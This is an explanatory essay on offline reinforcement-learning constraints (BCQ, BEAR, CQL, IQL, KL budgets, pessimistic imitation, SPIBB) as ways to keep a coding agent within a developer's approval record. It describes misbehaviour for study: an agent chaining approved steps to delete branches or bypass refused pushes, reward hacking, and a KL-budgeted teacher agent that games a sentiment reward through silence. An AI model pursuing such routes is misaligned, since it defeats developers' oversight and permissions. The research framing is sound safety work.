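Filtering out rare actions can also remove mistaken approvals. If a tired developer once approved a dangerous command, it would fall far below the threshold, as long as it is modelled as a separate action rather than as just another shell command. The benchmark's results on nine Atari video games show similar filtering. Most of the data came from episodes in which a partly trained agent acted at random a fifth of the time. BCQ beat every other method in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the same agent without its random moves. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues describe this as closer to robust imitation than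 to true offline reinforcement learning. Robust imitation is disappointing if the aim is a higher score, but it might satisfy an overseer who wants an agent to stay within its approvals. A filter that also removes package installs would not.

### Matching support instead of frequency

Kumar and colleagues objected to frequency because it limits performance. They argued that BCQ implicitly keeps the new policy's *distribution* of actions close to that of the old one. If the old policy acted almost at random, the new one has to do so as well, even where the data are good enough to learn something better. They proposed matching only the *support*, which allows any policy in the set

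Π_ε = {π : π(a | s) = 0 whenever β(a | s) < ε}

where β is the behaviour policy. A policy in this set may take a rare action every time, as long as the action's probability under β is at least ε.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of the distance between two distributions. If a policy always takes the same action, its divergence from the data is the negative logarithm of that action's share of the data. For the coding agent's record, always running tests gives 0.48, always installing packages gives 2.6, and always pushing to a feature branch gives 4.5. A limit of 1 would allow the agent to always run tests but not to always push, although both policies use only approved kinds of action.

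*ReFORM* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2026) proves that any finite limit on the KL divergence from the behaviour policy keeps the learned policy inside the support, but that a policy can be inside the support and still exceed any given limit. A limit on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, is worse for enforcing permissions because, however tight it is, some policy satisfies it while taking unsupported actions. For example, an agent that deleted remote branches rarely enough could stay within the limit.

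Choosing ε involves a trade-off, which Kumar and colleagues express as a bound on the gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value:

gap ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² · [C · δ + ((1 − γ)/γ) · L]

Here δ is the average error of individual updates under the data, C measures how far the allowed policies can stray from the states in the data, and L measures the value lost to the constraint. Lowering ε allows more policies, which raises C and reduces L. The bound is useful only if the data cover, even if only thinly, every state that an allowed policy can reach. For γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 9,900, so the bound shows the direction of the trade-off but not a realistic size for the gap. In *Frictional Q-Learning*, Kim and Lee (2026) similarly criticise error bounds for BCQ and related methods for becoming very loose over long tasks.

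Kumar and colleagues' algorithm, BEAR, cannot use Π_ε directly, because the behaviour policy is unknown. Instead it draws about five actions from the new policy and a similar number from the data, and limits a statistical distance between the two samples. With so few samples, the distance depends little on how common each action is, so it works as a rough test of support. On a million steps from a partly trained agent, BEAR consistently beat BCQ, which mostly performed about as well as plain imitation. BCQ also did poorly on random data, where BEAR exceeded the average score in the dataset. But BEAR relies on continuous actions, which is one reason Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues left it out of their Atari comparison. The same problem would arise in applying BEAR to a coding agent that chooses among commands.

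A later method called InAC ignores how often a supported action appears in the data. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* explains that InAC makes the probability of a supported action proportional to exp(A(s, a)/η), where A is the action's advantage over the policy's average and η controls how strongly the policy favours better actions. Unsupported actions get zero probability. An action's share of the data cancels out, so 11 approved pushes count as much as 600 test runs.

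Support matching is closer than frequency matching to how permission works, since an approved action stays approved even if the agent rarely needs it. But it treats careless approvals the same as considered ones. A threshold low enough to keep every rare but legitimate action will also keep many rare mistakes. Refusals could help distinguish the mistakes from the legitimate actions, but BCQ and BEAR don't take refusals as input.

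### Building the limit into the policy

The weak point of these methods is their estimate of the support. Kumar and colleagues distinguish BCQ from BEAR, but *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) puts them in the same category because both depend on an accurate model of the behaviour policy. The paper's method needs no such model. It allows any action within a set distance of a recorded one, which works only if nearby actions have similar effects.

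*ReFORM* also uses a generative model, which first learns to turn random numbers from a bounded region into actions like those in the data. The model's parameters are then fixed, and a second policy learns which numbers from that region to feed into it. Any number the policy picks produces an action that the generative model could already have produced, so there is no need for a penalty whose weight someone has to tune. Using the same settings for 40 simulated tasks, *ReFORM* outperformed comparable methods that were tuned separately for each task.

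Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, tried a related approach on a real robot hand. They trained a policy on real data, improved it in simulation by steering its random inputs, and returned it to the robot. Average success over eight tasks rose from 37.8% to 89.9%, compared with 59.5% for the best alternative. An unconstrained learner tends to exploit the simulator's errors and learn movements that fail on the real robot. Steering the inputs made this harder by constraining actions to those the original policy could produce. The constraint was not strict, because the main version also adds a small correction that can take an action slightly outside that range.

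Restricting a policy to actions found in the data doesn't remove every value error. In one experiment in *LASER*, a policy restricted this way still got stuck against a wall because the Q-network overestimated the value of some of the allowed actions. Rewarding the policy for varying its actions solved the problem. *LASER* also notes that a poorly trained generative model can produce actions outside the data. These methods therefore restrict the policy to actions the model can produce, which may differ from those in the data.

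The actions in these experiments are lists of numbers. Language-model agents pose a more basic problem, because a language model normally gives at least a tiny probability to every possible command. Allowing every command with nonzero probability would therefore exclude almost nothing. A support constraint on such an agent needs a minimum probability, and rare but legitimate actions can again fall below it.

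### Approved steps, unapproved results

Suppose the agent edits a test file so that running it deletes a remote branch, and then runs the tests. Editing files and running tests are the two actions that pass the 0.3 threshold, but together they do something the developer has never approved or refused. The agent could also edit the project's automation settings so that the server merges every feature-branch push into the main branch, even though the developer has refused direct pushes to the main branch eight times.

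Offline reinforcement learning treats this kind of recombination as a benefit because it can let a learner outperform its data. Yu, Huey and colleagues describe how a support-constrained policy can repair a failure by using actions from another trajectory. Fujimoto and colleagues' guarantee likewise concerns the best path a learner can assemble from recorded transitions, even if no recorded episode followed the whole path. Recombination is safe for value because the rewards along the path still add up, but someone who approved each step in a different task has not approved the combination.

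Under a strict reading of the definition of support, running the edited test file would be unsupported, because adding the delete command puts the project in a new state and nobody has approved running tests in that state. A practical system misses this because it describes states coarsely, perhaps by the type of command and the current branch rather than by the contents of every file. A finer description would catch more of these combinations, but fewer situations would match the record, so the agent would have to ask more often.

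Some results also depend on a running total that the state description may omit. A developer who approved one email to a customer has not approved 5,000 sent one at a time. Limits on effects can help with both problems. If the server rejects all branch deletions from the agent's account, a deletion will fail whichever approved step triggers it.

### How one mistake leads to others

A single wrong action can also take the agent out of the situations its data cover. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong, which is why the first of Levine and colleagues' two bounds grows quadratically. Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived that bound for programs that copy an expert, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. At an error rate of 1%, a learner that never recovers from a mistake makes, on average, about 2 mistakes in a 20-step task and about 37 in a 100-step task. A learner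 that recovers immediately makes an average of 0.2 mistakes in the shorter task and 1 in the longer one.

A permission predictor could fail in the same way. It might classify 99% of requests correctly in the situations its record covers, but one error may put the project in a condition that the developer never saw, where the 99% no longer applies. BCQ partly protects against this because its paired Q-networks favour actions that lead to familiar states. But they only lower the value of unfamiliar states, and a large enough expected reward can outweigh that reduction.

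*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) aims for the slower, linear growth with a method called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The extra loss over a task of H steps is then roughly uHε, where ε is the error rate in the learner's own states and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small. Otherwise u can be as large as H, and DAgger loses its advantage over plain imitation. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the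 expert.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can avoid quadratic growth if the expert always does the same thing in the same state. The learner must also train with logarithmic loss and use the same parameters at every step, and the policies it can represent must include the expert's. If the expert's choices vary, quadratic growth remains possible in general. Developers' choices probably do vary, since the same person may approve a request in the morning and refuse it in the evening.

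For a coding agent, u depends mostly on whether someone can undo the action. Version control makes a wrong edit easy to reverse, so the developer can correct the agent afterwards. But nobody can restore a colleague's branch once the agent has deleted the only copy, so the agent has to ask before deleting it.

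## Penalising departures from the data

BCQ and BEAR keep a learner near its data by ruling actions out. A softer method leaves every action available and penalises unfamiliar ones. It needs no cut-off between supported and unsupported actions, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. Conservative Q-learning applies the penalty by lowering the estimated value of actions missing from the data. A second approach, common in training language models, penalises a policy for behaving differently from a model trained to imitate people whose behaviour the designers trust.

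### Lowering the value of unseen actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL). The learner looks for the Q-function that minimises

α · E_s[ log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − E_{a∼β} Q(s, a) ] + ½ · E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ]

The last term is the usual squared error between a recorded action's value and its Q-learning target. The part in the first square brackets is the penalty, averaged over the states in the data, and α is its weight. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum, so it is large whenever any action in the state, recorded or not, has a high value. The penalty subtracts from this the average value of the actions the behaviour policy β took, so it is largest where the high values belong to actions missing from the data.

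Suppose a state has two actions and the data contain only one of them. The network estimates Q = 3 for the unseen action and Q = 1 for the seen one, so their softmax weights are e³/(e³ + e¹) = 0.88 and 0.12. The slope of the penalty with respect to each action's Q-value is that action's softmax weight minus its share of the data, or 0.88 − 0 = 0.88 for the unseen action and 0.12 − 1 = −0.88 for the seen one. With α = 1 and a step size of 0.1, one gradient step on the penalty lowers the unseen action's value from 3 to 2.91 and raises the seen action's value from 1 to 1.09.

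The squared error stops the seen action's value from rising indefinitely by pulling it back towards its target. Levine and colleagues describe recorded actions as anchored in this way. The unseen action has no such anchor, so its value keeps falling, but more and more slowly. When it reaches −2, the seen action's value is still near 1, and the unseen action's softmax weight is only 0.05.

The slope compares an action's weight with its *share* of the data, so CQL also marks down actions that are present but rare. In the version of CQL that evaluates a fixed policy π, setting the slope of the whole objective to zero shows that each update lowers an action's value by α · (π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1). Suppose all 973 of the developer's approvals came from one state, and π chooses the four approved kinds of action equally often. With α = 1, the first update would make these changes:

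| Approved action | Share of approvals | Change in estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 61.7% | +0.6 |
| Edit a source file | 29.8% | +0.2 |
| Install a package | 7.4% | −2.4 |
| Push to a feature branch | 1.1% | −21.1 |

Like BCQ's frequency threshold, CQL strongly discourages feature-branch pushes, which it would penalise about nine times as heavily as installs. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the resulting underestimate of a policy's value as the Pearson χ² divergence between the policy and the data. For a policy that always takes one action, this equals 1/share − 1, where share is that action's share of the data. The result is 0.6 for always running tests and 87 for always pushing. A KL penalty of the same weight would be only 4.5 for always pushing, so CQL penalises rare actions much more heavily.

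### What the lower bound covers

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, then with high probability CQL does not overestimate the current policy's value in any state in the dataset. The bound applies to the average over the actions the policy takes, not to each action separately, so CQL can still overrate common actions, as it does in the table with running tests.

Without the second part of the penalty, CQL gives a lower bound on the value of every action, but it is far more pessimistic. On one dataset from the hopping robot, it underestimated the policy's return by 157, compared with 7 for standard CQL. The penalty does fix the severe overestimation it was designed to fix, which two other methods still showed. BEAR overestimated on all three datasets in the comparison, once by about 1,400, and taking the lowest of 20 separately trained Q-networks gave overestimates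 between about 2,500 and 885,000.

The proof also assumes that every action, however unfamiliar, has some positive probability in the data, because the formula divides by that probability. It covers tables, linear functions and a simplified mathematical model of neural networks, but not the deep networks people actually train. When CQL also improves the policy as it learns, the bound holds only if the policy changes slowly.

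The α required depends on the amount of data. The sufficient weight in the theorem shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to a state, so four times as many visits halve it. A learner with perfect knowledge of the environment could use any α above zero. In practice, people choose α by trial. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) settled on weights of 5 and 10 after tuning, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls those the typical choices and also tries 1. *RankQ* (2026) reports that published CQL results could not be reproduced with the original code and that scores differed greatly between random seeds. An overseer would learn little from knowing that an agent uses α = 5, because the number doesn't correspond to any particular set of actions.

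A fixed α also fails if the estimated reward is large enough. The slope of the penalty on a single action never exceeds α. It is 0.88α when the unseen action is at Q = 3, and almost exactly α at both Q = 30 and Q = 3,000. The slope of the squared error, however, keeps growing as an estimate moves further from its target. If a network treats an unseen action as similar to a recorded action with a huge reward, fitting the recorded action can keep the unseen action's value high despite the penalty. For rare actions, a large enough expected gain outweighs the amount the penalty deducts.

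Like BCQ and BEAR, CQL doesn't take refusals as input, so if the training data include many pushes to the main branch by people, it leaves the value of those pushes unchanged or even raises it.

### Implicit Q-learning and what followed

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced a way to train an agent without computing the value of actions that are not in the data. The method, implicit Q-learning (IQL), learns a value V(s) for each state s from the recorded actions alone. Minimising the ordinary squared error would make V(s) the average of those actions' values. IQL instead weights the squared error by τ when a recorded action's value is above V(s), and by 1 − τ when it is below. With τ above 0.5, this moves V(s) towards the value of the best recorded action.

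For example, suppose the data contain two equally common actions worth 2 and 10. With τ = 0.5, V(s) is their average, 6. It rises to 9.2 with τ = 0.9 and 9.92 with τ = 0.99, but never exceeds 10. V(s′) then replaces the maximum in the Q-learning target, so the target does not use value estimates for actions missing from the data. Kostrikov and colleagues proved that as τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best action within the support of the data. The final policy imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those worth more than V(s).

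IQL and CQL performed about equally on nine datasets from simulated walking and running robots, with total scores of 692 and 698. On six maze tasks, most of which required the learner to join pieces of poor routes into a good one, IQL scored 378 and CQL 304. IQL also trained about four times faster. But avoiding unseen actions during training doesn't stop the agent from taking them later. The policy in these experiments was a Gaussian distribution, which gives some probability to every possible action, including those missing from the data.

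The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents IQL as evidence that a learner can improve on its data without maximising over unsupported actions. No method is clearly best, though. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. The best methods often performed similarly on average, and different ones led in different environments. IQL overtook BCQ only after careful tuning, and plain imitation was much more competitive than earlier leaderboards suggested. The imitation result is encouraging for cautious designers, because imitation is the easiest of these methods to keep close to the data.

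Researchers have also begun to combine the two soft constraints. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) adds a pessimistic deduction to Q-learning with a KL penalty and proves guarantees for the combination. The guarantees hold for small tabular problems and may require data on several actions in each state, because the best policy under a KL penalty usually spreads its choices. *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) tested whether values from CQL or IQL could steer a finished policy as reliably as a KL penalty that anchors it to its original behaviour. Steering with CQL values did better than no steering in 4 of 12 settings, and steering with IQL values did so in 5 of 12, but neither beat the anchored methods overall.

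### Staying close to an imitation of a trusted person

A language model's commands are too varied to list, so its developers usually penalise divergence from a reference policy instead. The KL divergence of a policy π from a reference ρ is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ_a π(a) · log( π(a) / ρ(a) )

The KL divergence of π from ρ is the average evidence an observer would get from watching π act that π, rather than ρ, was choosing the actions. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. If ρ takes an action 1% of the time and π always takes it, the divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats. If ρ takes the action 1% of the time and π never does, the divergence is only 0.01 nats. Swapping π and ρ generally changes the divergence.

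In training, the agent maximises its reward minus λ times the divergence. *GARDO* (2025) gives the known solution, in which each action's probability is proportional to ρ(a) · exp(R(a)/λ), where R(a) is the reward. Suppose a harmful action is a million times less likely than a harmless one under ρ, and λ = 0.1. If the harmful action's reward is 1 point higher, the trained agent is still 45 times less likely to choose it. If its reward is 2 points higher, the agent is 485 times more likely to choose it. A small error in the reward can therefore turn an action that is very unlikely under ρ into the agent's most likely choice.

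Raising λ also limits what the model gains from training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Without any penalty, the hacking rate reached 49.8% in the setting that matched training. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but it kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's, so most of the benefit of training was lost. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent models, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, leave the KL penalty out.

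A finite KL divergence does at least stop a policy from taking actions that ρ never takes, since any such action would make the divergence infinite. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that total variation distance, which measures how much the probabilities assigned by two policies differ, lacks this property. If the reward is flawed, an agent constrained by total variation distance shifts as much probability as the limit allows onto actions that maximise the flawed reward, even if ρ is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person.

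### Why closeness to the imitator isn't enough

Nobody has a perfect copy of a person to use as the reference, so developers use an imitator trained to predict what people do. They hope that an agent close to the imitator will also be close to the people, but Cohen and colleagues showed that it may not be.

Their counterexample needs only one yes-or-no choice. Suppose the developer never deletes remote branches, the imitator gives deletion a probability of 1%, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero. The developer's divergence from the imitator is 0.01 nats, so the imitator is very accurate by the usual standard. But the agent's divergence from the developer is infinite, because the agent sometimes deletes a remote branch and the developer never does. Training an imitator limits how often it fails to predict what the person does, but does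 little to lower the small probabilities it gives to things the person would never do.

In familiar situations, more data shrink those probabilities. New situations are harder, because many models of the person fit the past equally well and differ only in their predictions for cases that haven't come up. A careful predictor has to give each of these models some weight. Cohen and colleagues analysed an idealised predictor of this kind, Solomonoff induction, which includes every computable model and gives a model whose program is n bits long a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

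Their main theorem concerns the moment when something happens for the first time, such as the agent's first job on a new server. The argument goes like this:

1. Take any model of the person. Now write a second model that makes the same predictions until the new event occurs, and from then on predicts that the person will do whatever maximises the agent's reward.
2. The second program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. It needs code to describe the event and the reward, a number that tells it how good a strategy to look for, and a small search routine. Its prior weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the first model's.
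3. Since the event has never occurred, both models have predicted the past equally well, and no amount of data has changed that ratio.
4. The imitator therefore gives at least a 2^−Δ share of its belief to the possibility that the person will start maximising the agent's reward. An agent that does so pays for the switch once, and after that its behaviour looks just like what those models predict.

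If Δ were 30 bits, the share would be about one in a billion, and the switch would add at most 21 nats of divergence, however long the agent went on acting. The amount of training data affects this bound only by making simple events that haven't yet happened harder to find. More data therefore helps very little, because Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

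The theorem doesn't show that an agent would find such a strategy, or that maximising the reward would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues take the second point from other work on imperfect rewards. The theorem does show that a small KL divergence from an imitator is not enough to guarantee that an agent's behaviour stays human.

### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model that was close to the best freely available models at the time but is now far behind them. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, while the unmodified model played the student and also served as the reference policy. After each reply from the student, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded.

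They first tried the usual penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each unit of KL divergence. But when the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. Raising the penalty enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

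The agents drifted towards saying nothing. An empty message from the teacher tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, worth 0.5. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it at the start to establish this silence, and then needed almost none to continue it. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent could not force the silence, but it still used most of its budget moving towards it.

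GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent v. unmodified model | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. unmodified model | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20-nat agent v. 10-nat agent | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is looser than it sounds, because it allows a policy to always do something that the reference would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agents had probably moved further from people than from the imitator. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as large a share of empty messages, although the divergence per word was lower. A designer who watches only the average divergence per word could therefore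 miss the change in behaviour.

The experiment supports part of the theory. The agents amplified a simple behaviour to which the imitator gave some probability, which is the step the theorem depends on most. But Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian predictor, and the agents were too weak to devise a clever reward-maximising plan. Silence is also simple for reasons specific to it, so the result doesn't confirm that reward-maximising plans in general are simple enough to incur only a small penalty.

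Real imitators can also be too confident in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate experts controlling simulated robots. Away from the demonstrations, where the networks should have been least certain, their predicted variance collapsed towards zero. A KL penalty then heavily penalises the agent for departing from a poor guess. If the agent's action differs from the imitator's by 0.1, reducing the predicted standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that part of the penalty from 0.5 to 50. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, solved the problem on these tasks. An imitator may therefore be too permissive or confidently wrong in a new situation, and in both cases the size of the penalty doesn't show how much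 the imitator has learned about the person.

### Taking the lowest plausible probability

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference policy, using a method from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). The imitator in that paper deliberately underestimates how likely the person is to take each action. It weights and ranks models of the person by how plausible they are given the person's past choices, and keeps each model whose weight is at least a small fraction κ of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any remaining model gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

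Suppose three models remain of how the developer would handle the request to "clean up old branches":

| Model (weight) | Delete local branches | List branches and stop | Delete remote branches too |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (50%) | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| B (30%) | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| C (20%) | 65% | 15% | 20% |
| Weighted average | 66% | 28.5% | 5.5% |
| Lowest | 60% | 15% | 0% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average of the models' probabilities. Measured against that imitator, always deleting the remote branches would use 2.9 nats of an agent's KL budget. The pessimistic imitator instead uses the lowest probability that any model gives each action. Measured against it, the same choice has infinite KL divergence, because model A gives it zero probability. The lowest probabilities add up to 75%, so the pessimistic imitator asks for help the remaining 25% of the time.

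If the true model of the person is among those that remain, the lowest probability any of them assigns is never higher than the true one, so any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is within the same budget of the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − κ/w, where w is its prior weight. They also proved that the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite, so questions become rare.

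In their worked example, an imitator copies a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent and a κ of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The theory is far looser than this result, since with equal prior weights the proved limit on the sum of cubes for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

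Half a million models are manageable here because each is a list of 12 simple settings. Nobody knows how to do the same for a language model, where the set would have to include every plausible account of how a person writes and acts. The method also requires the true model to be in the set, which is unrealistic when modelling a human being. In addition, κ must be well below the true model's prior weight, which nobody knows. The obvious substitute is an ensemble of separately trained imitators. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues are reluctant to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Networks trained on the same data in the same way may well make the same mistakes.

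*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) puts the pessimism into the reward instead. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible to receive −L, a very low reward that it has never received. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects to gain little from trying anything new and could lose a lot. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1, it hands control to a trusted mentor. With L = 999, it does so once it estimates about a 0.2% chance of ending up permanently at the worst reward. The mentor needs to know only one safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one.

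Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, and that its own planning never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. No computer can run this idealised agent exactly. The agent occasionally lets mentors take over, at random times, so that it can learn from them.

### Pessimism about approvals

None of these papers applies the pessimistic imitator to an approval record, so extending it to one is an inference. A permission predictor imitates the developer's verdicts, and it has the same difficulty with new cases. Its task is easier in one respect, because it has to predict only "approve" or "refuse" and not everything a person might type.

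Suppose three predictors fit all 1,000 verdicts equally well but disagree about deleting a remote branch:

- The first treats deletion as another push to a branch other than main, because the version-control program Git can use its push command for both. The developer approved 11 of 12 such requests, or 92%.
- The second treats it as one more request that leaves the main branch alone. The developer approved 973 of those 992, or 98%.
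- The third treats it as a risk to colleagues' work, like pushing to the main branch, which the developer refused all eight times.

With weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, the average prediction is 85%. An agent that acts alone when the average is above 80% would delete the branch. A pessimistic agent would ask, because the lowest prediction is 0%. For another run of the tests, all three predictors would agree, and the agent would continue without asking. It would therefore ask mostly when the record is ambiguous.

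This works only if someone includes the third predictor. If every predictor uses only the type of command, they will all give 92%, and taking the lowest adds no protection. A designer could build predictors that rely on different features, such as whether the action can be undone and whom it affects. But with too many unusual predictors, at least one would give almost any action a low score. Having the agent ask when a case is far from any past approval takes less computation, and so does a calibrated limit on the likelihood ratio, but both still need someone to choose which differences are relevant.

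The guarantee also doesn't make up for careless approvals, because the pessimistic imitator stays close to what the person does. An accurate predictor of Anthropic's testers would forecast that they would approve most dangerous commands, and even the lowest plausible forecast of approval might be high.

The method also relies on somebody being there to answer. If the agent reaches the remote branches at three in the morning, when nobody is available, it can't use the probability left over for asking. It must either wait or do something the developer has already accepted.

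## Falling back on a trusted policy where data are thin

When an agent has too little data to judge an action, it can do what an already accepted system would have done. Reinforcement-learning researchers call that system the baseline policy. For a turbine, it might be the conventional controller that has run it for years. The methods in this section let the agent improve on the baseline where it has plenty of data and make it copy the baseline elsewhere. CQL's penalty and the KL budget instead discourage unfamiliar actions to varying degrees.

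The goal is *safe policy improvement*. Given a fixed dataset and a baseline π_b, the learner looks for a new policy π that satisfies

P( ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ρ is a policy's expected total discounted reward from the starting state, ζ is the loss people will tolerate, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. "Safe" therefore means just that the new policy will probably not do much worse than the old one on average, which is reassuring only if the old one was acceptable.

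### How SPIBB uses counts

The best-known method is SPIBB, from Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. It works like this:

1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the data.
2. Mark every pair whose count is below a threshold, N∧, as uncertain.
3. Estimate the environment from the data, using the average reward and the share of each next state after every pair.
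4. In each state, give the uncertain actions exactly the probabilities they have under the baseline. Give all the remaining probability to the well-counted action with the highest estimated value. Recompute the values and repeat until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate one round of step 4 with four actions. The last column shows a variant that may lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it.

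| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline | SPIBB | Lower-only variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | No | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Neither version takes action 4 more often than the baseline does, even though it looks best, because its high estimated value might come from a few lucky outcomes. SPIBB also keeps taking action 1, which looks worst, because its estimated value is equally unreliable.

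### What the guarantee requires

Laroche and colleagues proved that SPIBB satisfies the definition of safe policy improvement with

ζ = 4V_max/(1 − γ) · √[ (2/N∧) · ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ] − [ ρ(π, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

V_max is the largest total reward possible, ignoring its sign, and γ is the discount factor. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. M̂ is the environment estimated from the data, so the final bracket is the new policy's estimated improvement.

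The square root limits the error in the estimated results of every well-counted action. This error can shift a policy's estimated value by at most 2V_max/(1 − γ) times its size. The proof applies this limit to both the new policy and the baseline, which gives the factor of 4. It groups uncertain actions with the well-counted action that came before, which works because both policies treat the uncertain actions identically. This step also assumes that the baseline collected the data.

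One of the test problems is a grid with 25 states and four actions, where reaching the goal earns 1 point and γ = 0.95. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. With δ = 0.1, and leaving out the apparent improvement, the formula gives these margins:

| Threshold N∧ | Guaranteed maximum loss |
|---|---|
| 20 | 126 |
| 1,000 | 18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.56 |
| 32,000,000 | 0.10 |

A policy can't lose more than 0.4 here because the lowest possible score is zero, so even a million visits to a pair would guarantee nothing. In their experiments, Laroche and colleagues mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20, which they treated as settings to tune.

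Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, found a similar gap on Wet Chicken, a 25-state simulation in which a boat earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. They wanted a guarantee that the new policy would score at most 8 below a baseline of 29.5, which is not demanding, since random actions score 20.7. They put the required threshold at 1,832,114 (their stated settings give nearer 2.1 million), but a threshold of 7 performed best in their experiments.

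Much of the required visit count comes from the term 2^|S|, which allows for an action that could lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by rewriting each action in the proof as a series of steps with two possible outcomes each. The algorithm stays the same, but the required count grows with the logarithm of the number of states instead of in proportion to it. For 100 states and four actions, a margin of 0.1 requires about 21 million visits per state-action pair instead of 100 million. The paper's tightest bound still requires more than 10 million.

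Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pooled the counts of state-action pairs known to share a random mechanism, such as the same chance of slipping everywhere on an icy grid. They also removed actions that the best policy would never take. Together these changes improved data efficiency by several orders of magnitude, but the method requires knowing the shared structure in advance.

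### The coding agent at a threshold of 20

Suppose again that all the developer's approvals came from one state, and count the actions that the agent actually executed. A threshold of 20 divides them as follows:

| Action | Executed | Share of executed actions | Treatment under SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 600 | 61.7% | Free to optimise |
| Edit a source file | 290 | 29.8% | Free to optimise |
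| Install a package | 72 | 7.4% | Free to optimise |
| Push to a feature branch | 11 | 1.1% | Copy the baseline: 1.1% |
| Push to the main branch | 0 | 0% | Copy the baseline: 0% |
| Delete a remote branch | 0 | 0% | Copy the baseline: 0% |

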